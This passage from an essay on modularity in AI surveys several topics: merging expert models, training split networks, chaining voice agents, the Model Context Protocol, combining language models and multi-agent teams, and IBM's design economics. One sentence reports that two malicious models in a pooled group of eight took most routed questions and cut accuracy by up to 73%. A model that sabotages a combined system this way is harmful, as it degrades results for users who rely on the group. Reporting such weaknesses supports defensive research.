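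The best model had 10.75 billion parameters and scored 47.2 on average, while the version with full-size experts had 33.27 billion and scored 45.5. The news expert needed only a rank of 1, which made it more than 99.9% smaller. Reasoning tests generally required higher ranks than knowledge tests, and the mathematics expert became slightly worse even at the highest rank that still made it smaller.

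Surprisingly, a rough copy of an expert can work better than the original. When all the experts ran on every token, the full-size version's score fell to 41.3, while the compressed version's stayed at 47.1. This may be because the full-size experts contained many changes that were harmless alone but interfered with each other, and compression removed some of them.

The Danish group, from the University of Southern Denmark and the company Ordbogen, took six published experts, rebuilt them in a different form and joined them again. Ai2 had no part in the research, and the people who had trained the experts didn't help. This is good evidence that the interface is usable. But the group trained no experts of its own for the study, so the results don't show whether a hospital and a ministry could each train one on private records and get a good joint model.

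### Letting the modules emerge

FlexOlmo and BAR require someone to choose the subjects in advance. That is easy for mathematics and code, but most text is harder to classify, and a new task may not belong to any subject on the list. EMO, by Wang and colleagues, instead trains one mixture of experts jointly, and the groups form during training.

The method uses the fact that a document is usually about one subject. During training, the router scores the experts for every token in a document and averages the scores. The experts with the highest averages form that document's pool, and every token in the document must use experts from it. The pool size varies at random because a model trained with one size worked badly with others. The researchers also calculate the penalty for uneven use of experts over many documents at once, so it no longer forces each document to use many experts.

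The model had 14 billion parameters, used 1 billion of them for each token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. Its experts formed groups for subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics. Keeping only the most relevant 25% of the experts reduced scores by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% reduced them by about 3. A single worked example was enough to identify the right experts for a task. With all its experts, the model scored within two points of the standard model on five sets of tests, though slightly lower on four of them.

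The finished EMO model has useful parts, but they were trained together. Wang and colleagues made a first attempt at separate development by taking out 32 experts, training them further and putting them back. The whole model improved, but it did not do as well as the 32 experts had done alone. EMO might therefore suit a laboratory that wants to train a model once and then assign parts of it to different teams.

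### Dividing the layers

A network can also be divided by depth into a pipeline, with one team training the early layers and another the later ones. The usual difficulty with a pipeline is that the later layers must be fitted to the way the early layers encode information. In *Mixture of Training*, Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues (2026) address this by training a smaller network first and using it as a frozen scaffold.

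Suppose the scaffold has two halves, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the new network will have halves *f*₁ and *f*₂. One team trains *f*₁ with the scaffold's second half after it, and another trains *f*₂ with the scaffold's first half before it. They then throw the scaffold away and connect the new halves:

$$\underbrace{a_2(f_1(x))}_{\text{first team}}, \quad \underbrace{f_2(a_1(x))}_{\text{second team}} \quad\longrightarrow\quad f_2(f_1(x)).$$

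The first half has to produce numbers that *a*₂ can use, and the second half has learned to use numbers from *a*₁, so the numbers should represent roughly the same things in both halves.

The group tested this on a 12-layer network with 1.3 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 15 is the uncertainty of choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Ordinary training reached 15.0. Two halves trained without a scaffold reached 38.9 when connected. A four-layer scaffold lowered this to 20.3, or to 19.3 if the halves were trained on different text. Dividing the network into four blocks instead of two raised perplexity to 24.8.

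A short period of joint training then reduced the figure from 19.3 to 15.9, and a longer schedule matched ordinary training at 15.0. The longer schedule, including the scaffold, used about 6% more computation than ordinary training, so it saves computation only if at least three networks share the scaffold. It could still finish sooner than ordinary training if the halves train at the same time on separate machines.

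Joint training also brings back some of the coupling, because once the halves have adjusted to each other, a team that replaces one will probably have to repeat the adjustment. People can use the scaffold to divide the work of building the network, but they may still have to maintain it together.

### When separate training should win

These experiments compare particular recipes, so they don't show whether separate training has a general advantage. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, try to prove that it can have one. They consider several datasets, each with its own frozen expert, and a gate that combines the experts by setting how much weight each gets on a given text.

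They measure error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written *D*, which is zero when a model's probabilities match the data and grows as they differ. Let *p*ₖ be dataset *k*, λₖ its share of the total, and *p*_λ the mixture. For any model π,

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \lambda_k D(p_k \,\|\, \pi)}_{\text{average error on the datasets}} = \underbrace{D(p_\lambda \,\|\, \pi)}_{\text{error on the mixture}} + \underbrace{J}_{\text{difference between datasets}}.$$

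The last term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the datasets are identical and largest if they have nothing in common. Since the error on the mixture can't be negative, a single retrained model has an average error of at least *J*.

For the gated experts, Cortes and colleagues prove that some gate keeps the error on any mixture below a bound that falls as *J* rises. If the datasets are completely different and the experts about equally good, the bound is roughly εₘₐₓ, the error of the worst expert on its own dataset. They conclude that the modular system beats a retrained one whenever

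$$\varepsilon_{\max} < J.$$

This comparison has a problem because the floor of *J* applies to the average error on the separate datasets, while the bound for the gated experts applies to the error on the mixture. The equation holds for every model, so the gated model has the same floor.

For example, suppose one dataset contains only text A, the other contains only text B, and each makes up half of the mixture. Then *J* is log 2, or about 0.69, and two perfect experts have no error, so the condition holds. The best single model gives each text a probability of one half. The gated model has to do the same, because its probabilities must add up to one. Both models have an error of 0 on the mixture and 0.69 on each dataset, so the gated model does no better than the single model.

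Any advantage of separate training must therefore come from something outside the equation, such as a network too small to learn everything or training examples that pull its parameters in opposite directions. The paper tests this more directly in experiments, including one where half the sequences count upwards and half count downwards. Two experts with a gate did better than single networks trained on an equal mixture, including one larger than the whole gated system.

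The advantage was smaller on real text. The average error per token on Wikipedia articles, computer code and educational web pages was 4.99 for the gated experts, 5.13 for a single network and 5.08 for an ordinary mixture of experts. These systems had only about 20 million parameters. The gate also needs the whole text before it can weight the experts, so it cannot be used while a model is generating text. A second router that uses only the earlier tokens worked nearly as well on the counting task.

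The theory also assumes that future texts will come from some mixture of the known datasets. A mathematics problem in Danish comes from neither a dataset of English mathematics nor one of Danish news, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. General models are useful largely because they can combine skills in this way.

### The no-free-lunch argument

Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a broader argument from the no-free-lunch theorem. According to this theorem, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose a program has to guess the answers to three new yes-or-no questions. If all eight patterns of answers are equally likely, every method gets 1.5 right on average, whatever it learned from earlier questions. Salatiello concludes that no single design can solve every problem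 well, so researchers should build modules for specific problems.

But the theorem applies to modular systems too. *Odds Law* (2026) uses it to show that dividing problems into parts gives no advantage on average over all problems, unless the division matches some structure in them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either one large network or many modules.

Real tasks are also far from a random sample of all possible problems. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) makes this reply about scientific research, where the regularity of natural law makes some ways of searching better than others. The tasks people give to AI systems also share a lot of structure. A network can learn grammar, arithmetic and how people behave once, then use them in both law and medicine. How well separate modules work depends on whether this shared structure is small enough to fit in an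 interface, which is Simon's question about near-decomposability.

### When the anchor becomes outdated

All these methods put a large amount of common structure into something that the separate teams do not control.

| Method | What the parts have in common | Who fixes it | If it is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A starting checkpoint | Whoever trained the checkpoint | Every copy needs training again |
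| FlexOlmo | A frozen anchor model and the form of a router entry | The anchor's publisher | Every expert needs training again |
| BAR | An anchor model, general example answers and a jointly trained router | A coordinating team | Every expert needs training again |
| EMO | Shared layers and a router | Nobody in advance; they develop in joint training | New groups of experts form |
| Mixture of Training | A scaffold with the same width and vocabulary as the new network | Whoever trained the scaffold | New blocks need the new scaffold; finished networks do not |

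An anchor is a very detailed interface. A programmer using Parnas's line-storage module needs to know only a few functions, but a FlexOlmo expert adapts to billions of frozen numbers that no one can summarise. An expert is therefore easy to replace, but the anchor is not, as with the published photograph network in the captioning example. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that upgrading BAR's anchor currently means retraining every expert. The compressed Danish experts have the same limitation because each is a list of changes to a particular anchor.

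Retraining an expert takes much less computation than training the anchor. In FlexOlmo, each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the anchor needed. Coordinating the organisations that contributed experts is harder. If there are seven, all seven must still have the data, computers and staff to retrain their experts when a new anchor appears. Otherwise the joint model loses some of its abilities, or everyone stays with the old anchor.

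BAR based its anchor on Olmo 2, although much of its new training data came from Olmo 3, a later Ai2 project. In an article accompanying the paper, Morrison and colleagues say they chose Olmo 2 partly because FlexOlmo had been built around it.

Microsoft Research suggests studying "empty foundation models", which would learn from a minimal dataset and get most of their abilities from plug-in modules. Such an anchor might go out of date more slowly because it would contain less that could change. This follows Parnas's advice to put only lasting decisions into an interface. But BAR's mathematics expert could not learn from rewards until the attention layers were unfrozen, so it may be difficult to make an anchor that is nearly empty but good enough to stay frozen.

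## 2022 to 2026: systems assembled from finished models

Developers can avoid depending on an anchor model by joining models that are already complete. A company might write a short program that connects one firm's speech recogniser, another's language model and a third's synthetic voice. The three suppliers do not need to know about each other. How well the result works depends largely on what information the connections can carry.

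### Text, vectors and tool calls

Suppose a customer calls an electricity company and agrees to a disconnection on Friday, while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Utility rules require the company to postpone it, because someone in the house may depend on the equipment. A transcript of the call includes the agreement but not the beeping, so a language model that reads only the transcript will probably schedule the disconnection.

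Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, wrote 183 scenarios to test telephone agents. In nearly all of them, the words stay the same while a change in the sound changes the right action. In one, a caller says "sign me up" sarcastically, which looks like consent in a transcript. The speech recogniser Mangla used left 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds out of its transcripts.

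Finished models can exchange three kinds of thing: text, vectors (lists of numbers from inside a network) and tool calls, in which a model names an action and fills in its details.

| Interface | What passes in the disconnection example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The customer's words | Tone, background sounds and anything the recogniser misheard |
| Vector | Thousands of numbers describing the sound | Whatever the sending network did not learn to keep |
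| Tool call | "Schedule disconnection", an account number and a date | Reasons and doubts, unless the form has a field for them |

When two modules exchange text, people can read what passes between them, and either module is easy to replace because almost any language model can use text. A vector can carry tone along with the words, but only a network that has learned that particular encoding can use it. Tool calls are the easiest to check automatically, but they usually carry the least information.

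Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *n-Musketeers*, connected language models by vectors. Several frozen models read the same question, and each contributes the list of numbers it has computed by the last word. These lists differ in length and meaning, so the researchers trained a separate table of numbers *W*ᵢ to translate each model's list *h*ᵢ into a common form:

$$z_i = h_i W_i.$$

A small network then condenses the translated lists into eight artificial "words", which go before the question that a final model answers. This improved scores by up to 22.9%. However, control experiments suggested that much of the gain came from putting trainable numbers before the question, regardless of what the frozen models had computed. A vector interface can apparently raise a score without carrying much of the information its designers intended, and nobody can check this by reading the numbers.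 Each new model also needs its own translation table.

### Speech: chains and direct models

*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most voice agents chain together a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. Many of these chains mix suppliers. One in *EVA-Bench* (2026) combines Deepgram's recogniser, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Cartesia's synthesiser. The main alternative is a direct speech model, which takes in sound without a separate recogniser and often also produces the spoken reply. OpenAI released one, GPT-Realtime-2, in May 2026. When it launched an earlier version, the company argued that a single model responds faster and preserves nuance, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says New Speech-to-Speech Model Designed for Customer Support*.

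The claim about speed is well supported. In *Conversation Coach* (2026), a system for practising difficult conversations at work, a direct model typically began to reply after 1.4 seconds and a chain after 4.2 seconds. The chain stayed in character better, but this may be because it used a different language model. Engineers can shorten a chain's delays. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes a chain that predicts from the first few words which information the user will need and starts looking it up before the user finishes speaking.

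The claim about nuance is harder to assess. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines how much a transcript leaves out for a particular task. If *A* is the audio, *T* the transcript and *Y* the correct answer, the loss is

$$\Delta I = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y),$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose half the people who say "sounds amazing" to a salesperson mean it and half are being sarcastic. The words alone reveal nothing about which it is. If the tone always settles it, the audio provides one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the transcript loses all of it. For a question about the capital of France, the loss is zero.

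Billa predicted that where the loss is close to zero, a direct model would behave like a chain containing the same language model. To test this, Billa built chains from the recogniser Whisper and the language models inside three direct models. When sorting news stories by topic, the direct model Ultravox and its matching chain had an agreement score of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In a question about a mountie at a subway station, both mistook "a mountie" for "Amante", lost the clue that the scene was in Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

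On emotion and sarcasm, agreement fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, as Billa had predicted. But the direct models rarely used the extra information well. The best chain identified 52% of emotions in clips from the TV series *Friends*, while the three direct models with published parameters identified between 30% and 44%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the chain on emotion and beat it on sarcasm, by 68% to 60%.

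Billa then examined two of the models and found that each produced something like a transcript internally. Erasing text information reduced their accuracy to almost nothing on every task, while erasing pitch and loudness usually reduced it much less. The second model, Qwen2-Audio, still gave different answers from its chain fairly often, so not all direct models work like hidden chains.

The chains also handled noise better. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, the best chain lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points on tasks that could be solved from the words alone. The direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of those tasks. Whisper had been trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings, and every chain that includes it benefits from that training.

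Some of Billa's models were already old, but Mangla tested 28 newer systems in September 2026 and found a similar problem. Mangla measured how much better each system acted when given a call's audio than when given its exact words, then subtracted the same difference for a chain. Of the 23 systems that could be tested this way, 11 responded to sound significantly more than the chain did. The median score of all 28 systems on calls with an important sound was 34%, the same as the chain's.

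The four best systems identified the beeping monitor when asked what they could hear. Three of them scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none put the required hold on the account. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise these systems' scores by 4 percentage points, while perfect decisions would raise them by 28. Replacing a chain with a single model removes the transcript step, but the model still has to learn that the sound matters.

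Mangla also found that written descriptions can convey tone quite well. A text-only model given a description of each caller's voice acted correctly on up to 76% of emotional calls, while no system that listened to the calls without such descriptions exceeded 57%. The descriptions were unrealistically good because they were the instructions used to generate the artificial voices. With a real recogniser that labelled emotions and background sounds, the chain scored only about 6 points higher than it did with the words alone. Much of what a chain loses therefore depends on what its interface includes and whether the designers have a part that can supply it.

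Other losses are harder to repair. *GSLM2* (2026) reports that a small direct model did much better than a chain on two language tests, one of which measures whether a model can tell real words from invented ones. A recogniser may well turn an invented word into a real one, and the next model cannot detect the change. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples in which a direct model understood a request that a recogniser had garbled. But direct models make different mistakes. In another of the paper's examples, the direct model understood the kind of request but changed "rap" to "rock".

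A chain lets developers test one part alone. Mishra and colleagues test only the language model, but they give it transcription errors and sentences that arrive in pieces, as in a real call. Speech researchers found in the 1970s that realistic errors matter in such a test.

### Images: attaching an encoder

An image encoder usually passes its output to a language model as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The encoder might divide a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 256 square patches and produce a vector for each. A small connecting network converts each vector to the length the language model uses for a word. The language model then processes the 256 vectors as if they were words placed before the user's question.

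Training only this connection keeps the encoder and the language model separate, so a team can try another encoder by training another connection. Many engineers then also train the language model on questions about pictures, which improves its answers but fits it to that encoder. Neither step can restore details that the encoder has discarded. For example, many encoders learned by matching pictures with captions, which rarely mention which way a cup's handle points, so these encoders may discard that detail.

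In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues, a group mostly at Apple, examined whether the separate image encoder is worth having. They trained 457 models, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters. Some had an image encoder in front of the language network, while others passed image patches through one simple layer into a single network. They trained both kinds from scratch on images and text together.

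The two designs improved at almost exactly the same rate, with ten times as much computation reducing the prediction error by about 11%. The single network was slightly better when computation was scarce, needed fewer parameters and trained faster. After further training on questions about pictures, 1.5-billion-parameter versions scored 47.6 on average without an encoder and 46.8 with one.

This result is about whether a system should have parts. It provides little evidence about training them separately, because even the models with encoders were trained as a whole. In a smaller experiment more relevant to separate training, the researchers compared a model trained from scratch with one that started as a published language model, which had already learned from more than two trillion tokens of text. On captioned pictures, the model trained from scratch caught up after fewer than 100 billion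 tokens. On plain text and on documents that mix text with pictures, catching up could take as many as a trillion.

Shukor and colleagues conclude that training everything together may be cheaper. That is true for a laboratory that would otherwise have to train the language model too, but a laboratory that already has one, or can download one, saves up to a trillion tokens of training by starting from it.

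They also tried a mixture of experts, once with separate experts for images and text, and once with a router that learned its own assignments. The learned version was clearly better. Many of its experts specialised in images or text, mainly in the first and last layers, while those in the middle layers handled more of both. Separating images from text seems to suit only part of the network.

### Driving: keeping something to check

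Self-driving cars traditionally used a pipeline of separate programs. A perception program turned camera, radar and laser readings into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. A second program predicted where each object would go, and a planner chose the car's path. Separate teams could each measure the mistakes of their own program, and a person could read the data passed between programs.

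An object list contains only what its designers thought to include. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gave the example of chickens that want to cross a road and geese that want to stay where they are. A driver sees the difference and slows down only for the chickens. An object list might describe both groups as stationary birds, and adding a field for what birds intend would not help with the next situation the designers did not foresee. Tesla now uses an end-to-end network that learns to turn camera images into driving commands, so the information about the birds can pass through the network as vectors.

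Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a compromise in December 2025. Its networks exchange vectors and can be trained together, but the system also produces a readable list of objects and a map of the road. Separate software checks the planned path before the car follows it.

Such outputs are worth keeping even if the planner no longer needs them. A short conventional program can use them to reject a path that runs through a pedestrian's position. After a crash, engineers can find out whether the car failed to detect a cyclist or detected the cyclist but misjudged the speed. The outputs also make testing much faster, because engineers can count missed pedestrians after a single day. If they counted only deaths, a fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than the American average of a little over one death per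 100 million miles.

The readable list is weaker evidence in an end-to-end system than in a pipeline, where the planner plans only from that list. An end-to-end network could list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path as if nobody were there, much as the voice agents identified the medical monitor and ignored it. For this reason, Waymo checks the planned path directly. Public safety figures don't show which design drives better, because the companies also differ in their sensors, maps and choice of roads.

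### What the Model Context Protocol fixes

Tool calls are useful when a conventional program does something better than a neural network. A language model can pass a chess position to a chess engine, for example, and the engine will never return an illegal move. But every AI product used to need its own connection to every tool, so ten products and a hundred tools would need 1,000 connections.

In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a standard for these connections, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its main competitors adopted during 2025. Each product and tool now has to support the standard only once, so the 1,000 connections become 110. OpenAI's service for direct speech models also supports MCP, as PYMNTS notes, so a voice agent can use tools written for text.

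A product connects to a server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema that specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The language model uses this information to select a tool and fill in its inputs. The server then runs the tool and returns the result, which the product adds to the text given to the model.

MCP therefore fixes the form of a request but leaves most of its meaning to the descriptions. A schema can require the amount of a refund to be a number, but the tool's author has to state whether it is in pounds or pence, and the model has to use that information. The standard also does not guarantee that a tool gives correct results, or that a payment sent twice after a lost connection will charge the customer only once. A server can label a tool as safe or destructive, but under the standard, products should not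 rely on labels from servers they don't trust.

Natural-language descriptions create some coupling between modules. The model reads all the descriptions together before choosing a tool, so adding a second calendar tool may change how often it uses the first, even if the first tool's code is unchanged. A new version of the model may also respond differently to an ambiguous description. A developer who replaces the model or a tool can be confident that the two will still connect, but has to test again whether the model makes the right calls.

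### Combining language models

Developers can also combine several language models that could each answer a question alone. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 ways of doing this. Some methods choose one model to answer, some let models exchange text, and others combine the models' probabilities for the next word or their parameters. The study used two groups of three models, one of specialised models with the same design and one of general models from different organisations. The combination beat the best single model in 61% of cases, where a case is one method tested on one group in one subject.

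The average scores below show how much the method matters.

| Method | Three specialists | Three general models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| A model reads descriptions of the others and picks one to answer | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| Each model revises its answer after reading the others' | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| One model ranks the answers and another merges the best | 55.0 | 69.4 |
| Models compete, judge each other and train on the results | 70.7 | 65.8 |
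| A search adjusts the models' parameters | 72.9 | Not possible |

Simply letting the models read each other's answers made the average worse in both groups. The highest score in the table came from a search through the models' parameters, which requires the models to share a design. The method that trained on contests came next among the specialists. Both methods change the finished models. The single models received no comparable extra training, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training rather than from combining the models.

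Models can also take turns writing parts of one answer. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used three versions of the same model, saved at successive stages of its training. A small fourth model chose which version would write each stretch of 50 tokens. Later training had made the model better at following instructions but worse at recognising questions it couldn't answer. On a test of that ability, the best single version scored 63 and the combination scored 74.

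*Scaling Participation*, the study that contrasts Marin's single model with modular systems, applies such methods to models from many contributors. Feng and colleagues wrote to 236 researchers, received 61 models, and combined up to 32 of them. The models averaged 5.3 billion parameters. The best combinations scored about 17% higher than Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with more than twice as many parameters as all 32 together. This is impressive for independently made parts, but it doesn't show how they compare with the leading models of 2026.

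Choosing one model to answer became less reliable as the group grew, because there were more wrong choices. It was also easy to sabotage, since two malicious models in a group of eight received most of the questions and reduced accuracy by up to 73%. The three most successful methods all trained the contributed models further. The contributed models had different designs, so the researchers also had to train copies of one standard model to imitate each of them before combining parameters.

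Variety helped more reliably than size alone. The most varied groups of eight models did 14% better on average than the least varied. The combinations also solved more than 15% of the problems that none of the 32 models could solve alone. The best single model solved less than 4% of those problems when given 32 attempts, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

A model's own score barely predicted how much it would add to a group, with a correlation below 0.18 in every setting the researchers tried. As with the three models that voted on photographs, a model's own test results are a poor guide to its value in the group, even when the models exchange plain text and are easy to swap.

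### When several agents beat one

An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools and reacting to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the other three, they reported to a coordinator, talked to each other, or did both. The researchers gave teams and single agents the same tools and total computation, and tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations.

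On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. The average conceals enormous differences between tasks.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Using a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
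| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

(The last two columns give the change relative to the single agent's score.)

Kim and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why. In financial analysis, one agent could study news about a merger, another the company's filings, and a third its operations. A coordinator then needed only their conclusions. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of steps before examining anything in depth.

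A single agent crafted a wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks into place. When a team did the task, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the crafting was necessary, and the messages between agents used up computation they needed for reasoning. Each move also changes which moves are possible next, so an agent that relies on another agent's summary may have outdated information.

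Simon's idea of near-decomposability explains the difference between these two tasks. The financial questions divide into parts that can be worked on almost independently until the end, while the crafting task doesn't. Complexity doesn't explain the difference, because the tasks score almost the same on the researchers' measure of it, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The single agent's ability matters too. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams usually stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less to gain and coordination still adds overhead. The table fits this only roughly. One kind of team beat a single agent that scored 63% on office tasks, while the best team on command-line tasks gained almost nothing over a single agent that scored 34%. The software and command-line results come from only 20 problems per configuration, so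 small differences there mean little.

Checking the work seems to help. Teams without communication did worst on five of the six tasks, and their records showed mistakes spreading much further than in teams with a coordinator. But the researchers found no separate effect of spreading mistakes once their statistical model accounted for other drawbacks of coordination. A coordinator may help as much by dividing the work sensibly as by catching errors.

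That model used a task's number of tools, the single agent's score and measurements of how the teams coordinate to predict which of the five designs would work best, and it was right for 87% of configurations not used to fit it. Those configurations came from the same six sets of tasks, so a developer with a new kind of task still has to find out how well it can be divided. The gains in MoCo and the pooling study also depended on combining models with different knowledge. Three copies of one model can still save time on a merger by reading different documents, but they are likely to miss the same things when they read the same document.

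## Whether modules come as a field matures

Developers can now connect a language model to a hundred tools through one standard, but they still can't divide the model itself in a comparable way. If modules come as a field matures, this is normal for a young technology. Computers, the usual example, went through a similar stage and became modular as engineers came to understand them.

### How IBM divided the computer

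Until the early 1960s, manufacturers designed each new computer from scratch, according to the Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000). A program written for one machine would not run on the next. Customers had to rewrite their software whenever they bought a faster computer, so many refused to upgrade, as Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark recall on the podcast The Innovation Show.

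IBM solved this with System/360, a family of computers that all ran the same programs. IBM first set rules that every team had to follow, including which instructions a processor must accept and how a disk drive connects to it. Baldwin and Clark, who studied System/360's history, call these "design rules". Teams then designed about 25 modules separately, and IBM put them together and tested the result. *From Manufacturing to Design* (Lenfle and Baldwin, 2007) calls System/360 the first computer with a truly modular design and says the project nearly failed several times.

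The rules also let in outsiders. Engineers who knew the rules left IBM and built disk drives and other devices that plugged into IBM's machines. IBM could not easily stop them, because the connections were too simple to patent. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the industry, and 80% of them made modules instead of whole computers.

Baldwin and Clark's history also contains the best argument that modules come as a field matures. The first computers were tightly integrated, and before engineers could divide one well, they had to learn a great deal about them, especially which interactions between parts they could restrict without harming the whole. Brooks similarly said that AI researchers had divided intelligence before they knew its pieces.

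This shows that knowledge is necessary, but not that it is enough. Engineers who study a system for twenty years may still find that they can't restrict its most important interactions. Computers are also only one case, and people remember them because dividing them into modules worked.

### What a division is worth

Baldwin and Clark used a model from finance to estimate how much a company gains by dividing a product. Suppose IBM redesigns an entire computer, and the new version is worth *X* more than the old one. *X* is as likely to be negative as positive, and follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. IBM keeps the new version only if it is better, so its expected gain is

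$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X,0)] = \int_0^\infty x\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

Now suppose IBM divides the computer into *n* independent modules that share the same total variance, σ². Each module has a variance of σ²/*n*, and so a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. If IBM redesigns every module once and keeps only the improvements, the total expected gain is

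$$n \times \frac{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \sqrt{n}\times\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

With 25 modules, the gain is five times as large as with one. When a new computer has a better processor but a worse disk drive, a company with a modular design can use the new processor and keep the old drive, while a company with an undivided design has to accept both new parts or neither.

Trying several versions helps too. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* expresses the value of parallel attempts as the expected value of the best one. For 25 attempts at an undivided computer, that is about 1.97σ. Redesigning each of 25 modules once gives 2.0σ, about as much as building 25 complete computers and keeping the best. Making 25 attempts at each of the 25 modules would give nearly 25 times the gain from one attempt at the undivided computer. Lenfle and Baldwin report the same factor from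 a thought experiment based on System/360.

This would be very attractive to an AI laboratory, which can't afford 25 full training runs. But the calculation depends on assumptions that hold better for disk drives than for trained networks.

| Assumption | System/360 | Trained parts of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know the interface in advance | IBM wrote it down | Training determines what the numbers between parts mean |
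| A team can tell whether its new version is better | Engineers can test a disk drive by itself | A part can improve on its own test and make the system worse |
| Gains add up | A better drive and a better printer help separately | Two improvements often overlap or interfere |

Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, object to another assumption, that the values of the modules are uncorrelated. If every pair of modules has a correlation of ρ and the total variance stays the same, the factor of √*n* becomes

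$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

A correlation of only 0.2 between modules reduces the advantage of using 25 of them from 5 to about 2.1. If the modules always succeed or fail together, dividing the product gives no advantage. Experts trained beside the same anchor model might well be correlated, since a weakness in the anchor could limit them all.

The model also assumes that dividing a product doesn't make it worse. Rodrigues and Armada note that a company can afford some loss, because the chance to improve modules separately makes up for it. If *d* is the loss, one round of improvement covers it when

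$$d < 0.4\,\sigma\,(\sqrt{n}-1).$$

The limit is about 1.6σ for 25 independent modules, but about 0.4σ with a correlation of 0.2. More rounds would justify a larger loss, so it matters how long the interface lasts. IBM's current mainframes can still run programs written for System/360. BAR's anchor, by contrast, was already a generation old when its developers published the method.

Creating the interface also has a cost. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) subtracts that cost from the total value, and says that a module's value also depends on its "visibility", roughly how much other modules depend on it. Replacing a hidden module takes little work. The anchor in FlexOlmo or BAR is about as visible as a module can be, because every expert depends on it.

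The model helps show what would have to change in AI before dividing a system into modules became worthwhile, but it doesn't give a laboratory a number to act on. Practitioners who tried to use it kept asking Baldwin how to find σ for a real design, and she eventually concluded that for many technologies nobody can estimate σ reliably.

### Guessing the wrong division

A laboratory that wants to divide a model also has to decide how finely to divide it. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, simulated designers who had to make this choice without knowing the product's natural groups. The product consisted of 30 yes-or-no decisions in five groups of six. The value of each decision depended mostly on others in its group, with a few links between groups. The designers divided the decisions equally among anything from 1 to 30 teams. In each period, every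 team picked one of its decisions at random and reversed it if that would improve the team's own part of the product.

After 100 periods, averaged over 100 runs, products with the correct five teams scored 0.680 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single team scored 0.663 because it could try only one change at a time, but it reached 0.685 by period 1,000. With thirty teams, the score never rose above about 0.575. Each team made changes that looked good for its own decision and ignored the effect on the others, who then made changes that undid the benefit, so the score went up and down without much progress.

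Small errors did little harm, since three or six teams did about as well as five. When companies could also copy each other's best modules, the correct division scored 0.718. Each extra team then lowered the score by 0.0075 on average, and each missing team lowered it by 0.0059. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure should divide less.

Intel's Itanium chip, which had a team of up to 500, is an example from industry. Separate groups designed the modules without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When the team first combined them in 1996, the chip was too large to manufacture economically. Intel switched to a manufacturing process that made everything smaller. But when engineers then sped up slow signals in one module, they disrupted the timing in others, so a single change could create work for several hundred people.

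The one exception in the simulations was that dividing too finely was better than dividing too coarsely when companies only copied finished modules and never changed them. Choosing among finished language models resembles this case, whereas training the parts of a model is more like the main experiment. But copying worked well only when companies could see how good each module was, and a language model's own score does little to predict what it will add to a group.

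The simulation shows that building one large network can be sensible even if a good division exists, because a laboratory loses less by keeping everything together while nobody knows the division. It can't show whether intelligence has natural groups, since Ethiraj and Levinthal built five groups into their simulated product from the start.

### Modules when performance is ample

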